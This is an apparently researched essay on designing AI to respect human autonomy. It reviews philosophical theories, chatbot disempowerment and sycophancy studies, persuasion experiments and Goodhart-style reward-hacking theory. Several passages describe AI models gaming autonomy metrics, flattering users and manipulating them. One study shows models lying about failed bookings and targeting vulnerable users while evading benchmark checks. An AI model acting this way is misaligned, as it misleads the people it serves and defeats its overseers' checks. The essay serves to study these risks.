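The tests of endorsement and history are procedural, so any want can pass if it came about in the right way. Substantive theories also impose conditions on a person's values or attitudes. They owe much to Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and hardly forms wishes of her own. She seems wholehearted about this, so on Frankfurt's theory she may well count as autonomous. Hill thinks she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that even perfect information and reasoning would not change the wife's choice, because servility is part of who she is. To choose differently, she would need a conversion in her sense of self.

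People could come to defer to a very capable AI in the same way, so a rule against producing servile wants would be valuable. But if designers turned Babbitt's diagnosis into a goal, the AI would have a mandate to change anyone whose identity kept her from her "objective interests", as the designers understood them. That might include nuns, soldiers and devoted carers. Critics make a related complaint that, under the theories themselves, only lives approved of by people with one political outlook count as "autonomous".

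Weaker versions require only certain attitudes, such as self-respect or trust in one's own judgement. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. Because she trusts him and the medical science behind him, she comes to believe it and loses confidence in herself, though she can reason as well as ever. An AI with a reputation for being right could undermine a whole city's self-confidence in the same way. If designers scored the AI on how much residents trusted themselves, it could raise its score by flattering them. Carolyn McLeod requires that self-trust be justified by real competence, so self-trust based only on flattery would not count. But if the score measured only how accurately residents judged their own competence, the AI could still raise it by convincing incompetent residents that they were incompetent, without teaching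 them anything.

Andrea Westlund's theory holds that people are autonomous only if they are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. She counts only the one who will take up her critics' objections as autonomous, even if those objections never convince her. An examiner could test for this readiness, but an AI could also coach people to give fluent answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, though not about AI, when it notes that people who have embraced oppressive norms often defend them with confidence.

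Some relational theories build social conditions into the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana's requires that a person actually have power over the important matters in her life, whatever she thinks of her situation. This has the advantage that an AI could not meet the requirement by persuasion. An AI that ran everything might violate it simply by being in charge. But a woman who freely joined a strict religious order would not meet the requirement either, so an AI that maximized Oshana's kind of autonomy would have a reason to keep her out.

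*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) argues that theories of this sort give perverse results when people use them to limit paternalism. If respect for autonomy protects people from interference, and oppressed people by definition lack autonomy, then the people society treats worst lose that protection. Defenders of procedural theories add, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that their tests are quite strict, and that many victims of oppression may already fail them because their circumstances prevent real reflection.

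### Asking people how they want to change

Some AI researchers would judge changes in what a person wants by that person's own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what a person wants to want, from preference-change preferences, which concern how her wants may change. A man might wish he liked exercise (a meta-preference) and be happy for a friend to talk him into it but not for an app to use subliminal messages, even if he would like the result (a preference-change preference). They cite Colburn's argument that hidden influences undermine autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

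In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) note that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a system that got him to enjoy them would benefit him. They propose a procedure based on this idea, in which a recommender predicts how an item would change the user and asks permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. The recommender could also show users its estimate of their preferences so that they could correct it.

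Asking beforehand has a clear advantage over Christman's test, because the person who answers has not yet changed. But she has to rely on the AI's forecast. Suppose each of 1,000 articles would raise her liking for accountancy by a hundredth of a point on a ten-point scale. The AI could truthfully describe the effect of each article as negligible, even though together they would raise her liking by ten points. The AI could also ask a single vague question on her first day, such as whether she would like help to grow. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily a system could shift them.

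The AI can't work out a person's meta-preferences just by watching her. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues cite a proof that an observer cannot learn both how rational someone is and what she wants without making assumptions about values. If a resident says she wants to save money and then books a holiday, she may have given in to temptation or changed her mind. An AI that profits from holiday bookings would have an incentive to conclude that she changed her mind. The AI could instead go by what she would want after calm, informed reflection, but some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, so the right way to idealize her wishes also depends on her meta-preferences.

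### Governing the course of change

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on an AI's influence, including bounded influence. They treat preferences as having four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their scheme combines several of the philosophical ideas. Inner coherence resembles Frankfurt's harmony between levels of desire, and reflective endorsement resembles Christman's test.

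Each constraint can be met without serving its purpose. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring incoherence by how differently the layers would lead someone to act. In their example, a person works to support a family, until longer hours begin to harm the family. They would have the AI help that person revise the goal of earning more. But measured incoherence would fall just as much if the AI weakened the person's commitment to the family.

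An AI fails the test of reflective endorsement if the person, looking back, would prefer some "readily available" alternative to what happened. The AI could therefore pass by making sure that no better alternative was available. It could also satisfy epistemic integrity while telling her the true drop-out rate for nursing students and leaving out the grant. The constraint on empowerment loosens as the AI becomes surer of what she wants, so the AI could weaken it by making her more predictable.

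The constraints work better together than alone. An AI that weakened a parent's commitment to the family would use up some of its budget for influence, and the parent might later regret the change. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that theirs is the only correct set. They argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a music app with brief effects would need much less supervision than an AI that runs a city.

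### Where the theories agree

Nearly all of these theories rule out changing people by deceiving them or bypassing their capacity to reason. Dworkin's requirement of independence excludes both methods, as do most historical theories. Frankfurt's theory is the main exception because it depends only on the resulting state of mind. Secrecy is a common but imperfect sign of both methods. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out, for example, that a guilt trip can manipulate someone who is fully aware of it. They also criticize a draft of the Act for covering techniques that distort behaviour but not those that distort preferences, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does years later. The version enacted in 2024 still refers to behaviour.

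Designers could use this agreement to set limits on the AI's methods without also asking it to maximize authenticity. Most of the failures above arise because the AI is rewarded for producing more endorsement, less regret or greater coherence. A ban on deception doesn't create that incentive, although the AI could still look for forms of influence that fall just outside the ban.

Designers can also use different standards for respecting wants and for creating them. Narayan suggests that the state should treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. An AI could apply that low standard when deciding whose wishes to respect, and a much higher one to its own attempts to change what people want. It would leave the Deferential Wife to live as she chooses but would not be allowed to make anyone else like her. This answers much of the charge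 of paternalism, provided the AI can't avoid the higher standard by paying someone else to persuade people.

The theories disagree about influence that is honest but one-sided. Suppose the AI answers all the resident's questions, tells her nothing false, and argues patiently and well for bookkeeping but never for nursing. If she ends up wholeheartedly wanting to keep accounts, that desire is her own under Frankfurt's theory. It probably is under Mele's too, since the AI worked through her reasoning. Christman's answer depends on how she would feel if she learned that the AI had taken a side, Oshana's on whether she still has the power to become a nurse, and Ashton and Franklin's on whether she had agreed to the AI's attempt to influence her.

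## What do present AI systems show?

No present AI system maximizes human autonomy, so studies of today's chatbots can show only what happens when systems are optimized for related proxies. Companies train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers and partly on written principles, and they track how much people use the chatbots. Designers who wanted to measure how free people feel might well use approval or engagement as a proxy.

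Studies of chatbots cover the three parts of autonomy unevenly. A chatbot can mislead people or influence what they want, but it doesn't set wages or allocate flats, so these studies provide little evidence about how AI affects people's options.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk:

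- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a resident's unfounded suspicion that the nursing college rigs its admissions.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether a good daughter would stay at home.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for instance by having the chatbot write her resignation letter and sending it unchanged.

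The ratings describe potential distortion because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next. For example, a chatbot may write a resignation letter that expresses exactly what the user wanted to say. The researchers looked separately for signs of "actualized" distortion, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The researchers found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgments in none.

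Reality distortion usually began when a user sought confirmation of a belief. Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it. Claude rarely invented facts outright. Some users believed that relatives, colleagues or government agents were watching them, and Claude told them their evidence was a "SMOKING GUN". In cases of actualized action distortion, people sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

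Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualized distortion are probably too low, since they could detect it only if it showed in the same conversation. They would miss anyone who never noticed the distortion or never came back to complain. But classification errors could make the figures too high. In the researchers' check of 50 conversations, the larger model's ratings matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to measure the error rate for something that occurs in about one in 1,300 conversations, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as precise.

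The study's definition also leaves out a person's circumstances. A prisoner can count as fully empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. The study would not have detected an AI that took away every job but one, as long as the resident knew what was happening.

### Why the approval ratings matter most

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They found that, for all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

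For anyone designing an AI to value autonomy, the users' ratings matter more than the rate of severe cases. The rate describes how people used one company's chatbot during one week, and the company can change the chatbot. The ratings suggest that users like these conversations, so training the chatbot on user approval may make them more common.

Among interactions with actualized distortion, those in which the user had adopted a false belief also received more approval than average. Those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments received much less, often because the user had expressed regret. (The rated interactions are a separate sample, so they can include value judgment cases although the main sample had none.) A company can therefore use approval ratings to detect harm that users notice, but relying on those ratings rewards false beliefs that users have sincerely accepted. Similarly,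 Carroll and colleagues' Bob gives high scores to conspiracy videos once he believes them.

There are more innocent explanations for these ratings. People rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something other than the part the model flagged, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also be unrepresentative, though the pattern held across topics. The flagged conversations had only the potential for harm, so some of the approval surely came from people who received a good letter and were right to be pleased.

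Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings could reflect a robust human wish to defer. If someone has thought about it and prefers to let a chatbot plan her week, an AI that respected her autonomy might have to do so. On Wall's second reading of autonomy, she could hand over most of her decisions and still lead a life she had chosen. But someone who is exhausted and wants the question to go away could give the same thumbs-up, so we can't tell the two apart from the rating alone.

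The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. New models had come out shortly before the sharp increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

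Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone. They commonly train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. The larger the sample, the more the preference model affects which answer is selected. The share of disempowering answers didn't change substantially as the samples grew. This preference model therefore lacked the strong bias towards disempowering answers that the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't protect people's autonomy either.

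The grader in this test, another language model, sometimes gave different verdicts to two answers with identical advice because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to score well with this grader could learn to add the phrase and keep making people's decisions for them.

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots can rule out some of the innocent explanations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic version, which readily affirmed what they had done. Compared with the other half, they ended up surer that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in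 quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers heard only one side of these conflicts, so some of the participants may have been in the right. A companion experiment with 804 people avoided this problem by using written disputes in which most human readers had blamed the same person. Participants who imagined themselves as that person and read a sycophantic answer felt about 2 points more in the right. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether people later behaved differently.

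### What happens when approval becomes the target

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Although the models had already been through safety training, they learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

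The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the first setting susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, and a company that checked only average behavior would have missed the problem.

Safeguards worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. A user who no longer wants to go doesn't complain about a failed booking, so the model was doing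 on a small scale what the city's AI did to the rejected nursing applicants.

The simulation shows what such training can produce if some users reward bad behavior, but not how many real users would do so, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulated ones. Training over as many as ten steps did no more harm than training over one or two. However, the longer training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about whether planning further ahead makes influence more attractive.

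A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' ratings and made other changes, such as better use of memory, that may also have contributed to the problem. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete.

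OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people later resent, but it would do less to reduce influence that leaves people content, as when the assistant soothed Alice into eating badly without guilt.

Later experiments found similar problems when models were rewarded for persuasion rather than approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports misalignment in models trained to win over customers, voters and social media audiences. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model for persuasion alone could lead to misaligned behavior that nobody had asked for, although suitable safeguards reduced it. In both studies, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the harmful behavior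 was a by-product of the reward.

### Scoring chatbots on support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure directly how much 25 language models support people's agency. It tested six behaviors, using 500 simulated requests for each, and another language model marked the answers.

| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
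| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement the user makes in passing | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
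| Encourage learning | Guiding a student who asked for guidance, without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as the user's romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest average on avoiding value manipulation, 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. A difference between the behaviors helps explain this: some require a chatbot to resist what the user asks for, while avoiding value manipulation requires it to comply. Support for agency also didn't improve steadily as models became more capable. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

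People disagree considerably about which answers support agency. In a check with 468 human raters, each rater's scores were compared with the average of the others', and agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with the human average was 0.58, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for the average rater.

Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't use the scores as targets. A chatbot trained to raise them could ask a question before every answer and refuse all advice on careers. It could also go along with any strange value, including one the user had picked up from the chatbot.

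Several of the models tested in the earlier benchmark are now well behind the best available. A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), found the same general weakness. Models met 47.1% of the criteria for providing information in ways that preserve autonomy, and 34.4% of those for not intruding on users' own planning. The two benchmarks use different questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether models have improved.

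Developers tell their models to respect autonomy. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

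These documents mostly limit the methods a model may use and don't give it a quantity to maximize. The test of reflection has the same weakness as Christman's, because the AI may already have changed the person who reflects. A written principle also constrains a model only as far as training teaches the model to follow it. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

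### How far AI can change minds

The most persuasive AI systems now change people's views more effectively than expert humans do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions in conversations of about 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

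The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a conversation contained, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when a partner was telling them falsehoods, which weakens any safeguard that relies on users to object.

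Most of the effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the experiment on charitable giving, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

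All these people had agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot during everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a specific proposal, the covert arguments shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

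Users seldom gave the covert chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics, 40% of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned. This rarity doesn't fully explain why the covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open conversation did, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more chances heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Timing probably explains some of the gap, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old. But even people who had given the chatbot a chance in the last 24 hours moved by 0.099, less than a third of the effect of the open conversation. Users also found the covert version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

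This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily reshape people without their noticing. The study also found no sign that tiny nudges add up, as they did in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, where they eventually narrowed a person's choices. But the simulation had 10,000 nudges, while the average user of the covert chatbot had two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. The chatbot also followed one restrained instruction throughout, whereas the city's AI could keep whichever methods worked. Because the city's AI could also choose the news, plan the school lessons and arrange the meetings, it wouldn't have to wait for a subject to come up.

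Political opinions are also easier to measure than what people want from their lives. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial that came closer to studying preference shaping. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and reported whether they would choose support from an AI or a human in various situations. The paper concludes that the AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but that it shifted preferences even among people who hadn't. If that holds up, daily use can change whom people want to turn to without helping them more. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being.

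### Influence that leaves people better off

A change of mind can also leave someone better able to run her life. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that presented counter-evidence. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while a control group's fell by 1.4 points. A single tailored message without a conversation also had a large effect. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced such beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

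This influence respects autonomy by most of the standards philosophers have proposed, because it works through evidence and gives people a truer picture of their situation. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

AI can also extend what people can do. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. There were also signs that agents learned from the suggestions, which would leave them more capable even without the assistant. The study measured how well people did a job their employer had set, so it doesn't show whether they gained more say over their working lives.

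## Does a small error have to ruin the outcome, and what would limit the damage?

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic chatbot. People who had put a far more capable system in charge of a city might not be able to undo their mistake as easily, so it matters whether a slightly wrong value would make the city slightly worse or ruin it.

### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI whose score covers only some of the attributes that people value. Resources are limited, so the AI has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. They prove that if the AI's optimization settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by lowering that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one that the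 score covers.

This need not be a bad outcome, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which total value falls below any level you care to name:

- Total value rises with every attribute, and so does the use of resources.
- The score rises with each attribute it covers and ignores the others.
- The AI keeps going until its score is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
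- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The fourth condition tends to hold when each attribute matters less, or costs more, the more of it there is.

Suppose the city's designers care about three attributes of a resident's working life: how many options she has, how well she understands them, and how independent her preferences are of the AI. Total value is the sum of the three attributes' levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 99, so each further point in an attribute takes more resources than the last. The AI's score counts only options, and the AI increases them by taking resources equally from the other two attributes.

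| Options (the score) | Understanding | Independence | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

At first the AI helps, because the resident had few options and plenty of everything else. After the second row it does harm, but the score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score wouldn't notice the change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in their example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the designers reward, total value eventually falls below its starting level.

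The loss in the table is limited because the levels stop at 0. But understanding and independence could fall below 0 if the resident came to believe falsehoods and to want whatever the AI chose. Suppose an attribute at level x costs 2^x and the budget is 96, so that all three attributes could be at 5. By lowering understanding and independence from 0 to −5, the AI can raise options from 6.55 to 6.58. Total value then falls from about 6.6 to −3.4, and the AI would keep lowering the two attributes for even smaller gains in options.

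### Does the theorem apply to a real city?

The proof is valid, so any doubt must concern its assumptions. The most questionable one is that the AI can vary the attributes freely within its budget. In practice, many things people value are hard to separate. For example, when the resident learns about a grant for nursing students, she gains an option and also understands her situation better. The more of these linked attributes a score covers, the harder it is to raise them all while damaging the rest.

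An AI needs skill to raise its score without delivering what people value, so at any given level of ability there may be a margin of error within which a wrong score does little harm. The margin shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, so a city would stay safe only if its designers learned what people value fast enough to keep up with the AI. The model also assumes that more of any attribute always uses more resources, which guarantees trade-offs that may not always exist.

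Another assumption is that the AI doesn't care at all about what the score omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an AI that partly shares the real goal still tends to neglect whatever its evaluators don't measure, but the neglect need not be total. In the example with the squares, if the AI gives half its weight to the resident's total value and half to her number of options, it stops at levels of 8.1, 4.1 and 4.1, a total of 16.2, which is better than where she started. She ends up worse off than at the start only if her total value gets less than a third of the weight. In the harsher version with negative levels, caring even slightly about the right thing makes an enormous difference. Giving her total value just 1% of the weight is enough to stop the endless decline, and the total settles at about 6.4, though that is still much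 worse than the 15 she could have had.

### Are human values fragile?

Yudkowsky claimed more broadly in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by anything less than a detailed copy of human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind with nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition, which replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind seeks the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether the discoveries and relationships are real, much like an AI that maximizes how free people feel. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

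The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, traces this claim to extremal Goodhart. When a powerful optimizer searches far beyond familiar situations, a slightly wrong score may stop correlating with the right one, and the outcome it ranks best may be worth no more than a random one. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

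He also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure might ruin the future for each other. This could mean that the argument proves too much, or that no human should have that much power either.

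Yudkowsky has since put less weight on near misses, calling them unlikely with current technology in a later comment quoted in Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He expects an AI to get parts of a value roughly right in training and then to pursue something very different when it has more freedom to act.

Some people doubt that there is a single true value to miss. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, note that people's preferences are vague, depend on context and are often inconsistent even within one person. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether someone who once consented to let an AI run her life is autonomous. If their views are all reasonable, there is no single correct definition for an AI to be 2% away from. Its designers might do better to look for policies that are acceptable on every reasonable reading of autonomy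 than to keep refining one formula. This aim is more forgiving, but an AI can still miss it, because no reasonable reading favours 5,000 versions of one warehouse job over five jobs that really differ.

### Why searching harder can make things worse

Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about what happens to a true goal as a system pushes a proxy higher. The result depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, pushing the proxy higher keeps helping the goal. As extreme values become more common in the error, pushing harder becomes useless and then harmful.

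Suppose one in a thousand career advice schemes inflates its satisfaction survey score so much that it beats every honest scheme. If the AI tries ten schemes and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 1% chance that the ten include one of these. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99%, and the AI will almost certainly choose a scheme because its score is inflated.

The mathematicians proved their results for particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that a score leaves unconstrained. They cannot measure this, and they argue partly that nobody can measure it beforehand, because designers would need the exact goal they were unable to write down to know when optimization turns harmful. Maier and colleagues therefore want a deliberate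 limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable AI about their preferences to make a fixed objective safe. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is most attainable. D is larger the further an arbitrary objective would leave people below the level the designers consider safe. If an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and the designers insist on 0.5, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply.

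Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on the numbers used, although it gives a minimum and the real requirement could be higher. The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the AI generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real preferences are more connected than that. For example, someone who objects to hidden persuasion in careers advice would probably object to it in dating too.

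### How bad would a contented city be?

Suppose the AI has finished its work and the residents are content. They choose freely from their lists of options, but most of the alternatives are hopeless, and their preferences are mostly the ones the AI wanted them to have.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, would find little wrong if the contentment was real and lasting. She might complain that another policy could have made people even happier.

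Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences would first have to say which preferences count. If only present preferences count, the city is close to perfect, because the AI has made people's wants match their circumstances. If earlier ones count too, each of the 200 applicants whom the AI talked out of nursing lost something. If only informed preferences count, many present ones don't qualify, because they rest on a misleading picture of the alternatives.

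A defender of autonomy would say that the residents have lost something of great value even if they never miss it. But she could still rank the three distortions by harm. A padded list wastes people's time, though they may eventually find the real jobs on it. Choices without substance do more harm, but the residents still know what they would have preferred. Shaping their preferences does the most harm, because the residents no longer know even that.

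All three could agree that this is much better than extinction or mass suffering. The residents are alive and comfortable, and they still have friends. Yudkowsky's description of a worthless future doesn't fit their city well, unless autonomy is one of the few values whose loss destroys all the others. He does include "freely choosing" in his list of what makes a future worthwhile.

How long an error lasts may matter more than how large it is. If a year in a good city is worth 1, losing a tenth of that value every year for a thousand years adds up to a total loss of 100, while losing half of it a year for twenty years, until somebody fixes the problem, adds up to 10.

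Residents would notice some errors more easily than others, and they would complain most about the least serious distortion. Anyone who had to scroll through 5,000 vest colours would complain. Someone who couldn't pay her rent by working as a nurse would know that something was wrong, though she might blame the labour market. A resident whose preferences the AI had shaped would have no complaint, like the chatbot users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs, and she might resist any attempt to change the system.

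### Six remedies

No one has tested any of the following remedies on an AI that maximizes human autonomy, so the ratings are judgements about how each would probably work.

| Remedy | Padded lists of options | Choices without substance | Shaped preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximization | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Autonomy as a limit on action | Mostly blocks | Weakens | Weakens |
| Several proxies at once | Mostly blocks | Weakens | Mostly misses |
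| Uncertainty about the value | Blocks if the AI is cautious | Weakens | Misses if the AI can influence the answers |
| Comparison with inaction | Weakens | Weakens | Mostly blocks, but also blocks teaching |
| Revision by unshaped people | Mostly blocks | Mostly blocks | Weakens |

#### Optimizing less hard

Heitzig and Potham's AI favours better actions without always taking the best. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two other ways to limit optimization. Satisficers take the first action that is good enough, and quantilizers choose at random from a top percentage of actions.

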